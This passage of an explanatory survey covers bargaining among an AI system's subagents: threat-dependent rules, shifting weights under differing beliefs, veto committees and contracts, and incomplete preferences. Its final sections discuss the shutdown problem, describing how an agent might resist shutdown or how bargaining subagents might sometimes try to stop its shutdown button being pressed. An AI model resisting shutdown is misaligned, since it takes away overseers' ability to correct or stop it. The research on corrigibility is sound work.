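| The computer stands idle | (0, 0) | 0.577 | 0.667 | 20 | 0.536 |
| B keeps half an hour it already had | (0, 0.5) | 0.408 | 0.833 | 10 | 0.449 |
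| A fair lottery picks who gets the hour | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.608 | 0.631 | 22 | 0.549 |
| Each gets half an hour | (0.707, 0.5) | 0.707 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.586 |

The subagents get equal treatment in both of the last two rows, but A does much better with a guaranteed half-hour than with a 50% chance of the full hour, because half an hour already gives it 71% of its maximum utility. An observer who knew that A and B had equal standing would still need to know whether they had equal shares of the hour or equal chances of getting all of it.

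### Threats that pay

A subagent might also try to make the fallback worse for its opponent. Suppose A gains the ability to corrupt B's saved work, which would lower B's utility by one and leave A's unchanged. If A would do this whenever they failed to agree, the disagreement point is (0, −1), and Nash's rule maximises uA × (2 − uA²). The two still reach agreement, so A never corrupts B's work, but A's utility rises to 0.816 and it gets 40 minutes, twice what it got when the fallback was an idle computer. The weight on A rises from 0.536 to 0.620.

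As in Nash's theory of threats, the bargain rewards A for a harm it never carries out. The same thing happens under the CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive", a rule for games in which the players can pay each other. It gives player 1

½ × max(U₁ + U₂) + ½ × val(U₁ − U₂).

The first term is half of the most money the two players could make together. The second is half of what player 1 would get in a purely hostile game, where player 1 tries to maximize player 1's payoff minus player 2's and player 2 tries to minimize it. The players don't actually play this hostile game, but it determines which of them pays the other.

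Diffractor explains in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* how the CoCo value encourages players to invent ways of hurting each other. Suppose Alice and Bob have nothing to gain from each other, and Alice acquires a device that would cost Bob $1,000 and her nothing. The hostile game is then worth $1,000 to her, so the CoCo value requires Bob to pay her $500 not to use the device.

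The CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies a certain list of axioms, so avoiding this result means giving up one of them. Diffractor picks out the axiom that a player should never do worse by gaining more options. The game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, shows why one might reject it. If one car has no steering wheel, the other driver has to swerve. If that car had a steering wheel, the other driver could demand that its owner sometimes swerve too, so the extra option would leave the owner worse off. Bob might likewise pay Alice if the device were going to go off by itself and only his money could stop it, but that doesn't mean he should pay when she can choose not to use it.

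Diffractor's first remedy is a fallback called a correlated equilibrium, in which each player's action is the best response to the other's. If using the device cost Alice even a dollar, she would have no reason of her own to use it once talks had failed, so it would no longer affect the bargain. The players then split any gains beyond the fallback equally. But most games have many correlated equilibria, and Diffractor does not specify which one the players should use. Diffractor admits that the proposal leaves "a whole lot of path-dependence".

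Readers of the post raised further doubts. One replied that an agent free to choose its whole policy in advance could commit itself to driving straight on, so the threat isn't an absurd hypothetical. The same reader pointed out that players would have a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining, to get a better fallback. Another suggestion was to use what actually happens when bargaining breaks down as the fallback. Researchers could learn this only from cases where agreement fails. A system that sometimes deadlocks would provide such cases, but only for the kinds of conflict that had already caused a deadlock.

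Diffractor later proposed ROSE values, which resist threats much better. In the simplest case, one player can act and the other can only pay. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf and doesn't care whether he gives it to Alice or throws it away. Under the ROSE value, she pays him one cent, just enough to make handing it over worthwhile. A player who threatened $1,000 of harm, at no cost or benefit to himself, would be in Bob's position and could expect about a cent instead of $500. The price again depends on when the players bargain. Bakers who bargained only after baking would go out of business, so if the ingredients cost a dollar, Bob should make the deal before he bakes, when Alice would have to offer $1.01 to change what he does.

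Diffractor proved that, in the simplest case, this is the only solution that meets a few conditions, including immunity to threats, but had no such proof for games in which both players can act. Giving players buttons that destroy each other's utility leaves the ROSE payoffs unchanged. Some conditional threats still seemed to work, and Diffractor regarded the proposal as unfinished.

In pure bargaining problems, such as dividing the hour, the ROSE result largely doesn't depend on the disagreement point. This is useful for subagents because an observer might be able to predict a compromise without knowing how the system handles a deadlock. But some of these problems have several ROSE solutions, where the CoCo approach gives only one, and A and B may prefer different ones. Diffractor tentatively suggested letting the players bargain again over which solution to use, and then again if necessary,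 expecting that they would soon be arguing over very small differences. It was still unclear what the disagreement point in those further rounds should be.

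## 2017 to 2018: Subagents that hold different beliefs

In nearly every bargain so far, the parties wanted different things but agreed on the facts. Parts of one system might also disagree about the facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch showed that fixed weights are inefficient when parties hold different beliefs, because they can both expect to gain from a bet. His parties were principals, meaning people, companies or states that share a machine. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) repeated the result with a worked example about a cake.

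### A bet on the colour of a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other believes.

If the robot always splits the cake, both get 20. Suppose they instead program it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this to splitting.

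A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. With weight w on Alice, giving her the whole cake scores 30w, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − w), and splitting it always scores 20. The robot therefore gives Alice everything if w is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if w is below 1/3, and splits the cake if w is in between, whatever the colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but then either Alice or Bob would expect no more than 20.

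### How the weights move

Critch and Russell's theorem describes every Pareto-optimal policy, where a policy is a plan that gives an action for each possible series of observations. At each step, the machine must choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations | actions) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations | actions) × E₂[U₂].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁(observations | actions) is the probability that the first party's initial beliefs (its prior) gave to what the machine has observed, given the machine's actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility that party expects from the action under its updated beliefs. The machine therefore multiplies each party's starting weight by how well that party predicted the observations.

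Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The last three columns of the table give the weighted sum for each choice.

| | Weight on Alice | Weight on Bob | All to Alice | Split | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the cake | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
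| After a red cake | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| After a green cake | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

A smaller disagreement might not change anything. If Alice were 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, a red cake would raise her weight to 0.6. That is below 2/3, so the robot would still split the cake. The bet would give each of them an expected 18, so neither would want it.

The proof first shows that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. This is true because the machine can choose between policies at random, so the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a convex region. Second, Critch and Russell treat the weights as the odds of an imaginary coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and the machine should maximise her utility. If it lands tails,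 the same is true for Bob. The machine never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how it landed, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives the new weights. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, no observation would be evidence about the coin, and the weights would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

The new weights also match the payouts from a betting pool. If Alice and Bob each put in $50 and spread it over the two colours according to their beliefs, Alice has $45 on red and Bob has $5. If the cake is red, they divide the $100 in proportion to those bets, and Alice gets $90. Gamblers call spreading money according to beliefs Kelly betting. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) explains how to derive both Kelly betting and Bayes' rule from a theory of Scott Garrabrant's, though its author found many open questions in the process.

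Small disagreements matter more when the subagents can divide something finely, like the hour of computing time. Nash's rule gave A 20 minutes and a utility of 0.577, and gave B a utility of 0.667. Suppose A now thinks some event has a 60% chance of happening before they divide the hour, and B thinks the chance is 50%. With a starting weight of 0.528 on A, the system gives A 27 minutes if the event happens and 12 if it doesn't. By their own beliefs, A expects a utility of 0.582 and B expects 0.674, both more than under the fixed division.

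### Who wins in the long run

If the robot divides many cakes, and Alice and Bob treat each cake's colour as independent of the others, each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by nine and each green one divides it by nine. After seven red cakes and three green ones, the ratio is 6,561 to 1. Alice's weight will eventually approach one even if her estimate is wrong, as long as it is closer to the truth than Bob's. For example, if 55% of cakes are red, Alice's estimate of 90% is far off, but Bob's estimate of 10% is further off.

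Economists had found a similar effect in markets. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only consumers' beliefs and how heavily they discount the future determine which of them survive in the long run. What they want from their consumption doesn't matter. This result can fail when markets are incomplete, meaning that people can't trade on every possible event.

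A system of subagents that followed Critch and Russell's rule for long enough would therefore tend to end up with one goal, that of whichever subagent forecast best. Forecasting well doesn't make a subagent's goal any better for the people who use the system.

### An agent on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that follows the rule in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. The agent moves around a grid called FrozenLake, which they modified to contain two goals. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 20% chance of sending the agent to the wrong square. The agent always knows where it is. They produced its policy with an algorithm that computed good actions for 331 divisions of weight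 between the principals.

In the first test, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2, but after eight moves it turned towards goal 1. Principal 1 had assigned each success a probability of 1 and Principal 2 had assigned it 0.8, so each success multiplied the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 1.25, and eight successes multiplied it by about six.

In the second test the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had given a slip zero probability, so its weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2. Eight successes had only changed the principals' relative weights, but this one slip removed principal 1's influence permanently, because a weight of zero stays at zero under the multiplication rule.

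Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal would expect at each point, by running 100 simulations from that point under that principal's beliefs about the world. In the first test, Principal 2 kept expecting the agent to reach goal 2 until the agent turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. In the second, Principal 1 knew immediately that it had lost.

The experiments show that, in a very simple world, the algorithm does what the theorem implies. They don't show that a trained network would develop such a rule by itself, because the researchers gave the agent both principals' beliefs and goals. NIPS accepted the paper in 2018 and published the reviews with it. One reviewer wanted more experiments, and another thought the work wasn't really reinforcement learning, since the agent calculated its actions from known models instead of learning from rewards. A third doubted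 that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one. The same reviewer also doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough.

### From two owners to two subagents

The theorem needs only two sets of beliefs and two utility functions, so it also applies to parts of one system. Critch suggested a link to the feeling many people have that observing the world can answer moral questions. A mind compromising between several sets of beliefs and values would shift towards some of those values as evidence came in, and Critch thought this might feel like discovering a moral truth.

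The imaginary coin makes such a system hard to identify from outside. A single agent that was unsure which goal was correct, and treated certain facts as evidence about that, could make the same choices as two subagents settling a bet. In either case, an operator could see the system's priorities change after it learned something with no obvious bearing on its goals.

It is less clear that subagents could meet the theorem's conditions. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's priors and have revised their own beliefs as much as they want to in response. Two owners might reach this stable disagreement, but parts of one system may share sensors and memory. If their beliefs differ only because they have seen different data, sharing the data should remove the difference. Critch notes that a party might bargain for information that only the other has, perhaps accepting a lower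 weight in return.

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe it as a robust result that honest, truth-seeking agents with the same prior should not knowingly disagree. A lasting bet between such subagents therefore requires different priors. Hanson (2006) argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that different priors are hard to justify. He proposes that an agent should be able to regard its prior as the result of updating on the fact that it was given that prior. Suppose a woman learns that she is more optimistic than her sister only because of a random draw of genes. The draw could as easily have gone the other way, and it had nothing to do with whether optimism is warranted, so Hanson's condition rules out her keeping a different prior from her sister's. To keep it, she would have to believe that the process that produced her prior tracked the truth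 better than the one that produced her sister's.

The same reasoning would apply to two subagents whose priors differed only because of the random numbers that a developer used to start training, but nothing forces the subagents to accept it. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses Wei Dai's example of a programmer who tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The robot can know how it got this belief and still keep it without breaking any law of probability. The post still treats the robot's position as wrong, but can't provide a rule that would lead the robot to change its mind.

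The post also distinguishes beliefs from values, which matters for consolidation. If two people find that their beliefs differ only by genetic chance, averaging the beliefs seems reasonable, but averaging their values does not. Subagents that reasoned this way would end up with the same beliefs and different goals. In the cake example, both would give red a 50% chance and the bet would be worth 15 to each, so they would split the cake instead and their weights would stay fixed.

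Subagents that can't share what they know might keep different beliefs indefinitely. But they might also be unaware that they disagree, and so would have no reason to arrange a bet. Shifting weights seem most plausible for subagents that can communicate well enough to make an agreement but can't or won't revise their priors.

### Whether the bet is a real gain

Some economists doubt that Alice and Bob should want the bet at all. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) point out that when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken, whereas nobody has to be mistaken when the trade comes from different tastes. The three economists therefore count a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and there is some single set of beliefs under which everyone would gain.

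The cake bet fails this test because Alice does better than splitting only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) propose a different condition, that everyone must gain according to each person's beliefs. The bet also fails this condition, because by Alice's beliefs Bob can expect only 3.

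Under either standard, no other policy would improve on always splitting the cake, and a robot that did so could use fixed weights. Critch and Russell's result thus depends on each subagent judging policies by its own beliefs alone. A designer who wanted a system's goal to stay fixed could reasonably prefer the economists' standards, although each subagent would expect to do worse under them.

### A history that the subagents planned for

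A system with shifting weights depends on its history differently from one whose subagents bargain in stages. In staged bargaining, an early deal can change the outcome by becoming the fallback for the next. Here the subagents make one agreement at the start that sets how every possible observation will change the weights. An observer who knew both subagents' priors and starting weights could calculate any later weights from the machine's record of observations and actions. The order of the evidence needn't matter. For example, seven red cakes and three green ones have the same effect on Alice's and Bob's weights in any order.

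The observer would still have trouble predicting the goal before the evidence arrived. Two copies of the same system working in different places could end up pursuing different goals, even if both followed the agreement perfectly. The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. As Critch notes, a machine that served only the first party would be Pareto-optimal too, and the theorem does not account for what each party could get without a deal. The earlier questions about fallbacks and bargaining rules therefore also apply to the starting weights.

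### When the loser wants to renegotiate

Once Bob has seen a red cake, he would rather cancel the bet, and Alice would rather cancel it after seeing a green one. Suppose either can reopen the bargain after seeing the colour, and neither gets any cake if they fail to agree. Nash's rule then splits the cake, because every other division or lottery gives a smaller product than 20 × 20. Each can therefore expect only 20 from the start. The bet raises what each expects by 7 only if the loser can't back out.

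Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach works only if the parties uphold the contract after its bets are settled, and Desai and colleagues warn that losing parties may be tempted to end the cooperation. In the frozen-lake experiment, the two losers would have had reason to withdraw at different times. After the first slip, Principal 1 could have withdrawn without losing anything. Principal 2 had no reason to withdraw until the agent turned, and by then Principal 2 had already lost most of its relative weight.

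The bet could hold among subagents if the weights changed automatically and no subagent could interfere with them. It would not hold in a committee whose members kept their vetoes, because if splitting the cake were the default, Bob would block any change that gave Alice all of it.

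## 2019 to 2025: Whether a committee of subagents becomes one utility maximiser

In 2019 John Wentworth thought that committees whose members each had a veto described people and markets better than a single utility function. By 2023 he had decided that the members would trade away their vetoes, leaving the committee with one utility function. Several researchers disputed the new argument, partly because some of them hoped to build AI agents whose preferences would stay incomplete.

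### A committee that never regrets a trade

*Why Subagents?* begins with a pizza eater who prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers having both pepperoni and mushroom to having just one. When choosing between pepperoni and mushroom, the eater keeps whichever is already on the pizza. These preferences could be completed by ranking either topping above the other. Wentworth thought this was misleading, because it assumes a hidden preference when the eater may want to keep what they have.

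He described the eater as a committee of two members, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushroom. The committee agrees to a swap only if it lowers neither member's utility. The smallest number of utility functions that can reproduce a set of preferences in this way is its order dimension, which is two in this case. Since no accepted swap makes either member worse off, no series of trades can work as a money pump.

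Wentworth also used committees to model choices that depend on history. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. He treats "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate states. Nobody can move from one to the other, so the traveller has no preference between them. In a market, the hidden part of the state is how much wealth each trader has. Two markets with the same traders and prices can hold different portfolios if different traders gained wealth earlier, and the traders won't agree to redistribute it.

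Economists had already asked whether people who cling to what they have are irrational. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, connected this habit with incomplete preferences. Suppose someone prefers pepperoni to mushroom but can't compare either with anchovy. They may refuse both to swap mushroom for anchovy and to swap anchovy for pepperoni. An observer who took each refusal as a ranking would conclude that mushroom is at least as good as anchovy, and anchovy at least as good as pepperoni. Yet the person picks pepperoni over mushroom, so the choices look intransitive. Mandler argued that this behaviour is harmless, because people who keep what they have don't end up with something worse.

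Accepting every swap between unranked options would be riskier. Mandler (2009) showed in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* that such swaps can leave a person worse off, while swaps between options they are indifferent about never do. Someone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom but ranks neither against anchovy would end up with a pizza they like less if they swapped pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom. An observer can't tell from a single choice whether a person is indifferent between two options or hasn't ranked them, so the observer has to watch a series of trades.

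### The pizza contract

The 2019 committee avoids losses but can miss gains. In *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, Wentworth credits Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, with convincing him that this undermines his earlier view. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the two of them having to share a pizza.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
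| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David receive random offers to swap their current pizza for another, and each can veto any swap. Both want to move from cheese to anything else, from anything else to sausage, and from mushroom to pepperoni. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They also veto the reverse swaps, so the committee moves to or from anchovy only when the other pizza is cheese or sausage.

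Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee then has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether both of them gain depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose that over 100 evenings they start with mushroom on 50 and anchovy on 50. They are offered anchovy on ten of the mushroom evenings and pepperoni on 30 of the anchovy evenings, and no other offers arrive. With each swap from mushroom to anchovy, David gains 2 and John loses 1. With each swap from anchovy to pepperoni, John gains 2 and David loses 1. David would gain 20 and lose 30 in total, so he should refuse the contract.

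Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. The two subagents draw lots when they sign, and David gives up his veto only with a certain probability. If that probability is one-third, they can expect ten swaps of each type. The expected number of anchovy pizzas doesn't change, and ten mushroom pizzas in effect become pepperoni pizzas, which both prefer.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
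|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 150 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 40 | 30 | 30 | 190 | 200 |
| John gives up his, David does with probability 1/3 (expected) | 40 | 50 | 10 | 210 | 160 |

The same method works for other offer rates. The expected number of anchovy pizzas rises smoothly with the probability that John gives up his veto and falls smoothly with the probability that David does. If anchovy becomes rarer when both give up their vetoes, as it does here, lowering David's probability can restore the original number. If anchovy becomes more common, lowering John's can do the same.

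The gains in the last row are averages over the draw. If David loses the draw and gives up his veto, he ends with 190 and John with 200. If David keeps it, he ends with 220 and John with 140. In either case, one of them does worse than with no contract and would like to cancel the contract. As with the bet on the cake, both gain on average only if the loser can't back out.

They could instead draw lots every evening, which would keep both totals close to the average. The committee would behave as if it put a weight of two-thirds on David's utility and one-third on John's, which makes anchovy and pepperoni equally good. But these weights don't determine how many pepperoni offers to accept, so the committee would also have to remember to accept a third of them. The same problem arose when subagents had to share an hour of computing time along a straight frontier.

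### Which utility function?

Wentworth and Lorell call a system's preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either of them. The pizza preferences meet this definition because the committee can't rank anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni. The scheduler's preferences met it once the engineer trimmed the fast plan. The 2019 pizza eater's preferences don't meet it, because every other option ranks clearly against both pepperoni and mushroom, and one can give those two toppings the same utility.

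If preferences aren't strongly incomplete, a utility function can always represent them. Options that the system can't rank against each other go into the same group. If X and Y are in the same group and the system prefers Z to X, it must also rank Y against Z, because otherwise its preferences would be strongly incomplete. It can't prefer Y to Z, because it would then prefer Y to X, so it must prefer Z to Y. One can repeat this argument to number the groups from worst to best.

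Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only utility maximisers are stable, since any other system could still gain from a contract. However, their utility function only ranks outcomes, so the argument supports a complete ranking but not the maximisation of expected utility, which also requires the independence axiom. When a reader asked in the comments whether that axiom would follow too, one of the two replied that he hadn't looked into it much and didn't know.

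It also leaves open which ranking the committee will have. As with the scheduler, there are five possible completions, including David's ranking of the pizzas and John's. Wentworth and Lorell don't establish which completion a system with many gaps would end up with. They write that if the members can sign any contract they like, "all we have left is a bargaining problem".

In the example with 100 evenings, David and John both expect to gain if the probability that David gives up his veto is between one-sixth and two-thirds. Nash's rule sets it at 5/12, which gives David an expected gain of 7.5 and John 15. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same probability because the frontier is straight there. Wentworth and Lorell's method gives one-third, so each expects to gain 10. Once they have drawn lots, the committee either ranks pepperoni above anchovy or is indifferent between them. Two identical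 committees that signed the same contract could therefore end up with different utility functions.

The committee's preferences also depend on which offers its members expect, even if their tastes and the pizzas stay the same. Suppose they expect 30 offers of anchovy and 10 of pepperoni, instead of the reverse. David would now always give up his veto, and John would give up his only sometimes. If John kept his, the committee would rank pepperoni above both anchovy and mushroom, and rank neither of those above the other.

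An earlier agreement could have a similar effect. If John had already given up his veto in exchange for something else, David would have no reason to give up his own, because he would already have all the swaps he wanted and each swap to pepperoni would leave him worse off by 1.

### Why the members might not sign

Wentworth and Lorell say that a system could be left with preferences that a contract would improve only if bargaining broke down. Such breakdowns may be common. One reader pointed out that contracts can take more effort to make than they are worth, and that even those that take no effort may fail when the parties have private information.

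The reader cited a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983. It concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item and can't be sure in advance that a trade would benefit both. Without an outside subsidy, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee that they trade whenever both could gain, because each has a reason to misstate their valuation. If each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1, even the best arrangement lets them trade only when the buyer values the item at least 25 cents more than the seller.

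John would have a similar reason to exaggerate his dislike of anchovy, since David might then agree to give up his own veto more often. Such exaggeration is less of an obstacle if subagents can inspect each other's goals, as parts of one system perhaps could. The reader also considered contracts that reveal private information only under agreed conditions, but expected these to take a lot of resources.

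Different beliefs can also prevent an agreement, as Wentworth and Lorell admit. Suppose John and David both expect ten offers of anchovy, but David expects 50 offers of pepperoni and John only ten. If John always gives up his veto, David will sign only if the probability that David gives up his own is at most 40%, and John will sign only if that probability is at least 50%. Lowering John's probability lowers both limits in proportion, so no contract of this type appeals to both. They might still agree on a bet about the offers, like Alice and Bob's bet on the cake.

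Trade can't close some gaps in preferences because the necessary offers never arise. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, a reader imagined John and David on a desert island, where a rescue boat may arrive with room for only one of them. Neither would sign a contract giving the other the place, since the survivor couldn't repay the favour later. Wentworth and Lorell's argument works only if every relevant swap has some chance of happening. If a swap has no chance of happening, the system can add a preference about it, but doing so wouldn't change its behaviour, so it has no reason to. Another reader noted that subagents might dislike making deals or drawing lots enough to prefer keeping their preferences incomplete.

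Markets offer a possible test. If a contract would help every trader, someone could charge a fee for arranging it, so Wentworth and Lorell ask economists who deny that markets have a utility function why they haven't profited from arranging such contracts. The lack of these contracts might mean that the obstacles to them are serious, or that markets are closer to having a utility function than economists think. The economics literature may not settle which, since a reader who had helped review it reported finding no general proof that markets lack a utility function.

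### Looking ahead instead of signing a contract

Elliott Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the committee's trouble comes from being short-sighted. Under the veto rule, John and David compare each offer only with the pizza they have and ignore the later offers it might lead to. Wentworth and Lorell had themselves found it odd that their subagents think about the future when they sign a contract but not when they trade.

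Thornley proposed a different rule, called Caprice. The agent never makes a series of trades if another available series would be at least as good for every subagent and better for at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining series. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know that someone will offer them anchovy and then, if they accept it, pepperoni. The veto committee refuses anchovy and keeps mushroom. Under Caprice, they can't end with mushroom because pepperoni is better for both, so they accept anchovy and then either keep it or swap it for pepperoni. They miss no gain that both wanted, and their preferences still have a gap.

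The rule creates a dilemma for the contract argument. An agent that can see the later offers doesn't need a contract, and one that can't see them won't know what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares the second agent to someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley replied that the agent can treat each choice as a lottery over what may follow. If John and David trade mushroom for anchovy and have probability c of later getting a chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni, John's expected utility is 1 + 2c, compared with 2 for keeping mushroom. David's is 3 − c, compared with 1. Both prefer to trade if c is above one-half, but if it is below one-half, John prefers to keep mushroom while David still prefers to trade, so Caprice permits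 either choice.

This answer works best when the agent plans for many trades together. Over the 100 evenings, Caprice would rule out vetoing every offer, because the random contract gives both David and John a higher expected total. An agent that planned for all those evenings in advance would have to choose a plan on the frontier, as the committee does when it bargains over a contract. The agent would not need to sign anything, but it would still have to choose between David's interests and John's.

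Thornley accepts that a designer who looks ahead could improve a short-sighted agent by filling its gaps, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution or the training of a neural network might act as the designer. But Thornley doubts that filling the gaps always helps. In his example, put in terms of pizza, a short-sighted agent picks mushroom or anchovy, and prefers either topping with extra cheese to the same topping without it. On half of all evenings, picking anchovy leads to an offer of mushroom with extra cheese, so picking plain mushroom is a mistake. On the other half, picking mushroom leads to an offer of anchovy with extra cheese, so picking plain anchovy is a mistake. Whichever topping the designer makes the agent pick, it makes a mistake half the time.

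Wentworth and Lorell instead count a change as an improvement if it moves probability from worse options to better ones. By that measure, a designer can still help. Suppose the agent has been tossing a fair coin at every choice, and the designer instead gives it one of two rankings, drawn at random. With 75% probability, the agent ranks mushroom with extra cheese above anchovy, and anchovy above plain mushroom. With 25% probability, it ranks anchovy with extra cheese above mushroom, and mushroom above plain anchovy.

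| | Mushroom | Mushroom with extra cheese | Anchovy | Anchovy with extra cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss at every choice | 37.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Ranking drawn at random | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The agent makes mistakes as often as before, but it now gets the better mushroom pizza three times as often, and its chances of getting each anchovy pizza haven't changed. Wentworth and Lorell's claim therefore still holds in this example. A designer who could give the agent foresight would do even better, because the agent would then make no mistakes and could keep the gaps in its preferences.

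Thornley concedes that an agent usually has a reason to protect its existing preferences but not a gap in them. With different preferences, it would make choices that it now considers worse. If it filled a gap by coming to prefer anchovy to mushroom, it would choose anchovy, which it doesn't now consider a worse choice. Foresight may remove the pressure to fill a gap, but the gap could still close by accident or through further training.

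### Petersen's rule and the mule

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proved that agents can keep incomplete preferences without accepting sure losses or missing sure gains. The agent follows a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, it rejects any available plan that it considers worse than another, or exactly as good as one it has rejected. If several plans remain, it avoids those that are worse than a plan that was available earlier, and picks freely among the others.

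The proof covers agents that make a new plan at every step, agents that work backwards from what they predict they will do later, and agents that choose one plan and stick to it. For agents that keep replanning under uncertainty, Petersen has to assume that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. The results hold for any number of choices and options, which answers Wentworth's worry that small examples had made incomplete preferences look safer than they are.

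An agent might follow this rule and still come to act as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. Petersen's main reply is the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up. But the mule picked its direction arbitrarily and could just as well have walked to the water. According to Petersen, the agent's preferences are still incomplete as long as both plans were acceptable at the start.

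Wentworth objected in the comments that this changes the meaning of the question. People who worry about trammelling care about what the agent does, and after its first decision it behaves like an agent with complete preferences. In his view, the rule just makes all the trammelling happen at the start.

Petersen replied that the difference shows up when the agent faces a new set of options. Suppose it picked anchovy over pepperoni. An observer might conclude that it prefers anchovy, but it could pick pepperoni next time. If the observer concluded instead that it was indifferent, they would expect it to choose anchovy with extra cheese over pepperoni every time, but an agent with a gap in its preferences might still choose pepperoni.

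How well a single ranking predicts the agent's behaviour therefore depends on how much its original plan covers. If the agent planned for its whole working life at the start, an observer might never see behaviour that a single ranking couldn't explain. Such behaviour would appear more often in an agent that often met choices it hadn't planned for. A similar issue arose in models where moral theories bargain inside one person, because the compromise depended on how many decisions the theories settled together.

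Unexpected options can also limit what the agent can choose. Suppose it gives up pepperoni to get anchovy, and then someone offers to swap the anchovy for mushroom. The agent can't compare mushroom with anchovy, but mushroom is worse than the pepperoni it gave up, so it must keep the anchovy to avoid a loss overall. Its earlier trade has in effect given it a preference for anchovy over mushroom.

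Petersen proved a limit on how far this can go. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can rank everything within a group but nothing across groups. However many surprises it meets, it can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. With only mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, there are two groups, and the agent never has to favour pepperoni over anchovy or the reverse. If no new options appear, no trammelling occurs.

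The limit doesn't apply to all five pizzas. Everyone ranks cheese below both mushroom and anchovy, so it would have to be in the same group as each of them, but mushroom and anchovy can't share a group because the agent can't rank them against each other. The data-centre scheduler has the same problem, since its default plan ranks below both the fast and the thrifty plans. Neither committee's preferences can be divided into the groups that Petersen's guarantee requires.

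### An agent that won't fight shutdown

Thornley wants to give AI agents preferences closer to this tidy form, which rank courses of events only when shutdown comes at the same time in each. *The Shutdown Problem* begins his case for leaving gaps in preferences with a theorem about why it is hard to make a useful agent that lets people turn it off. Suppose an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between being shut down today and working until next week. The agent has a reason to resist shutdown if next week's work becomes slightly more attractive, and a reason to seek shutdown if the work becomes slightly less attractive. If the agent instead had a gap in its preferences between the two options, it would still prefer neither after small changes like these.

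Wentworth worried that such an agent could fill the gap by internal bargaining. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he described it as two subagents, one that always prefers the shutdown button pressed and one that always prefers it unpressed. Each could let the other have its way when the other had more to gain. The whole agent would then sometimes try to get the button pressed and sometimes try to prevent it.

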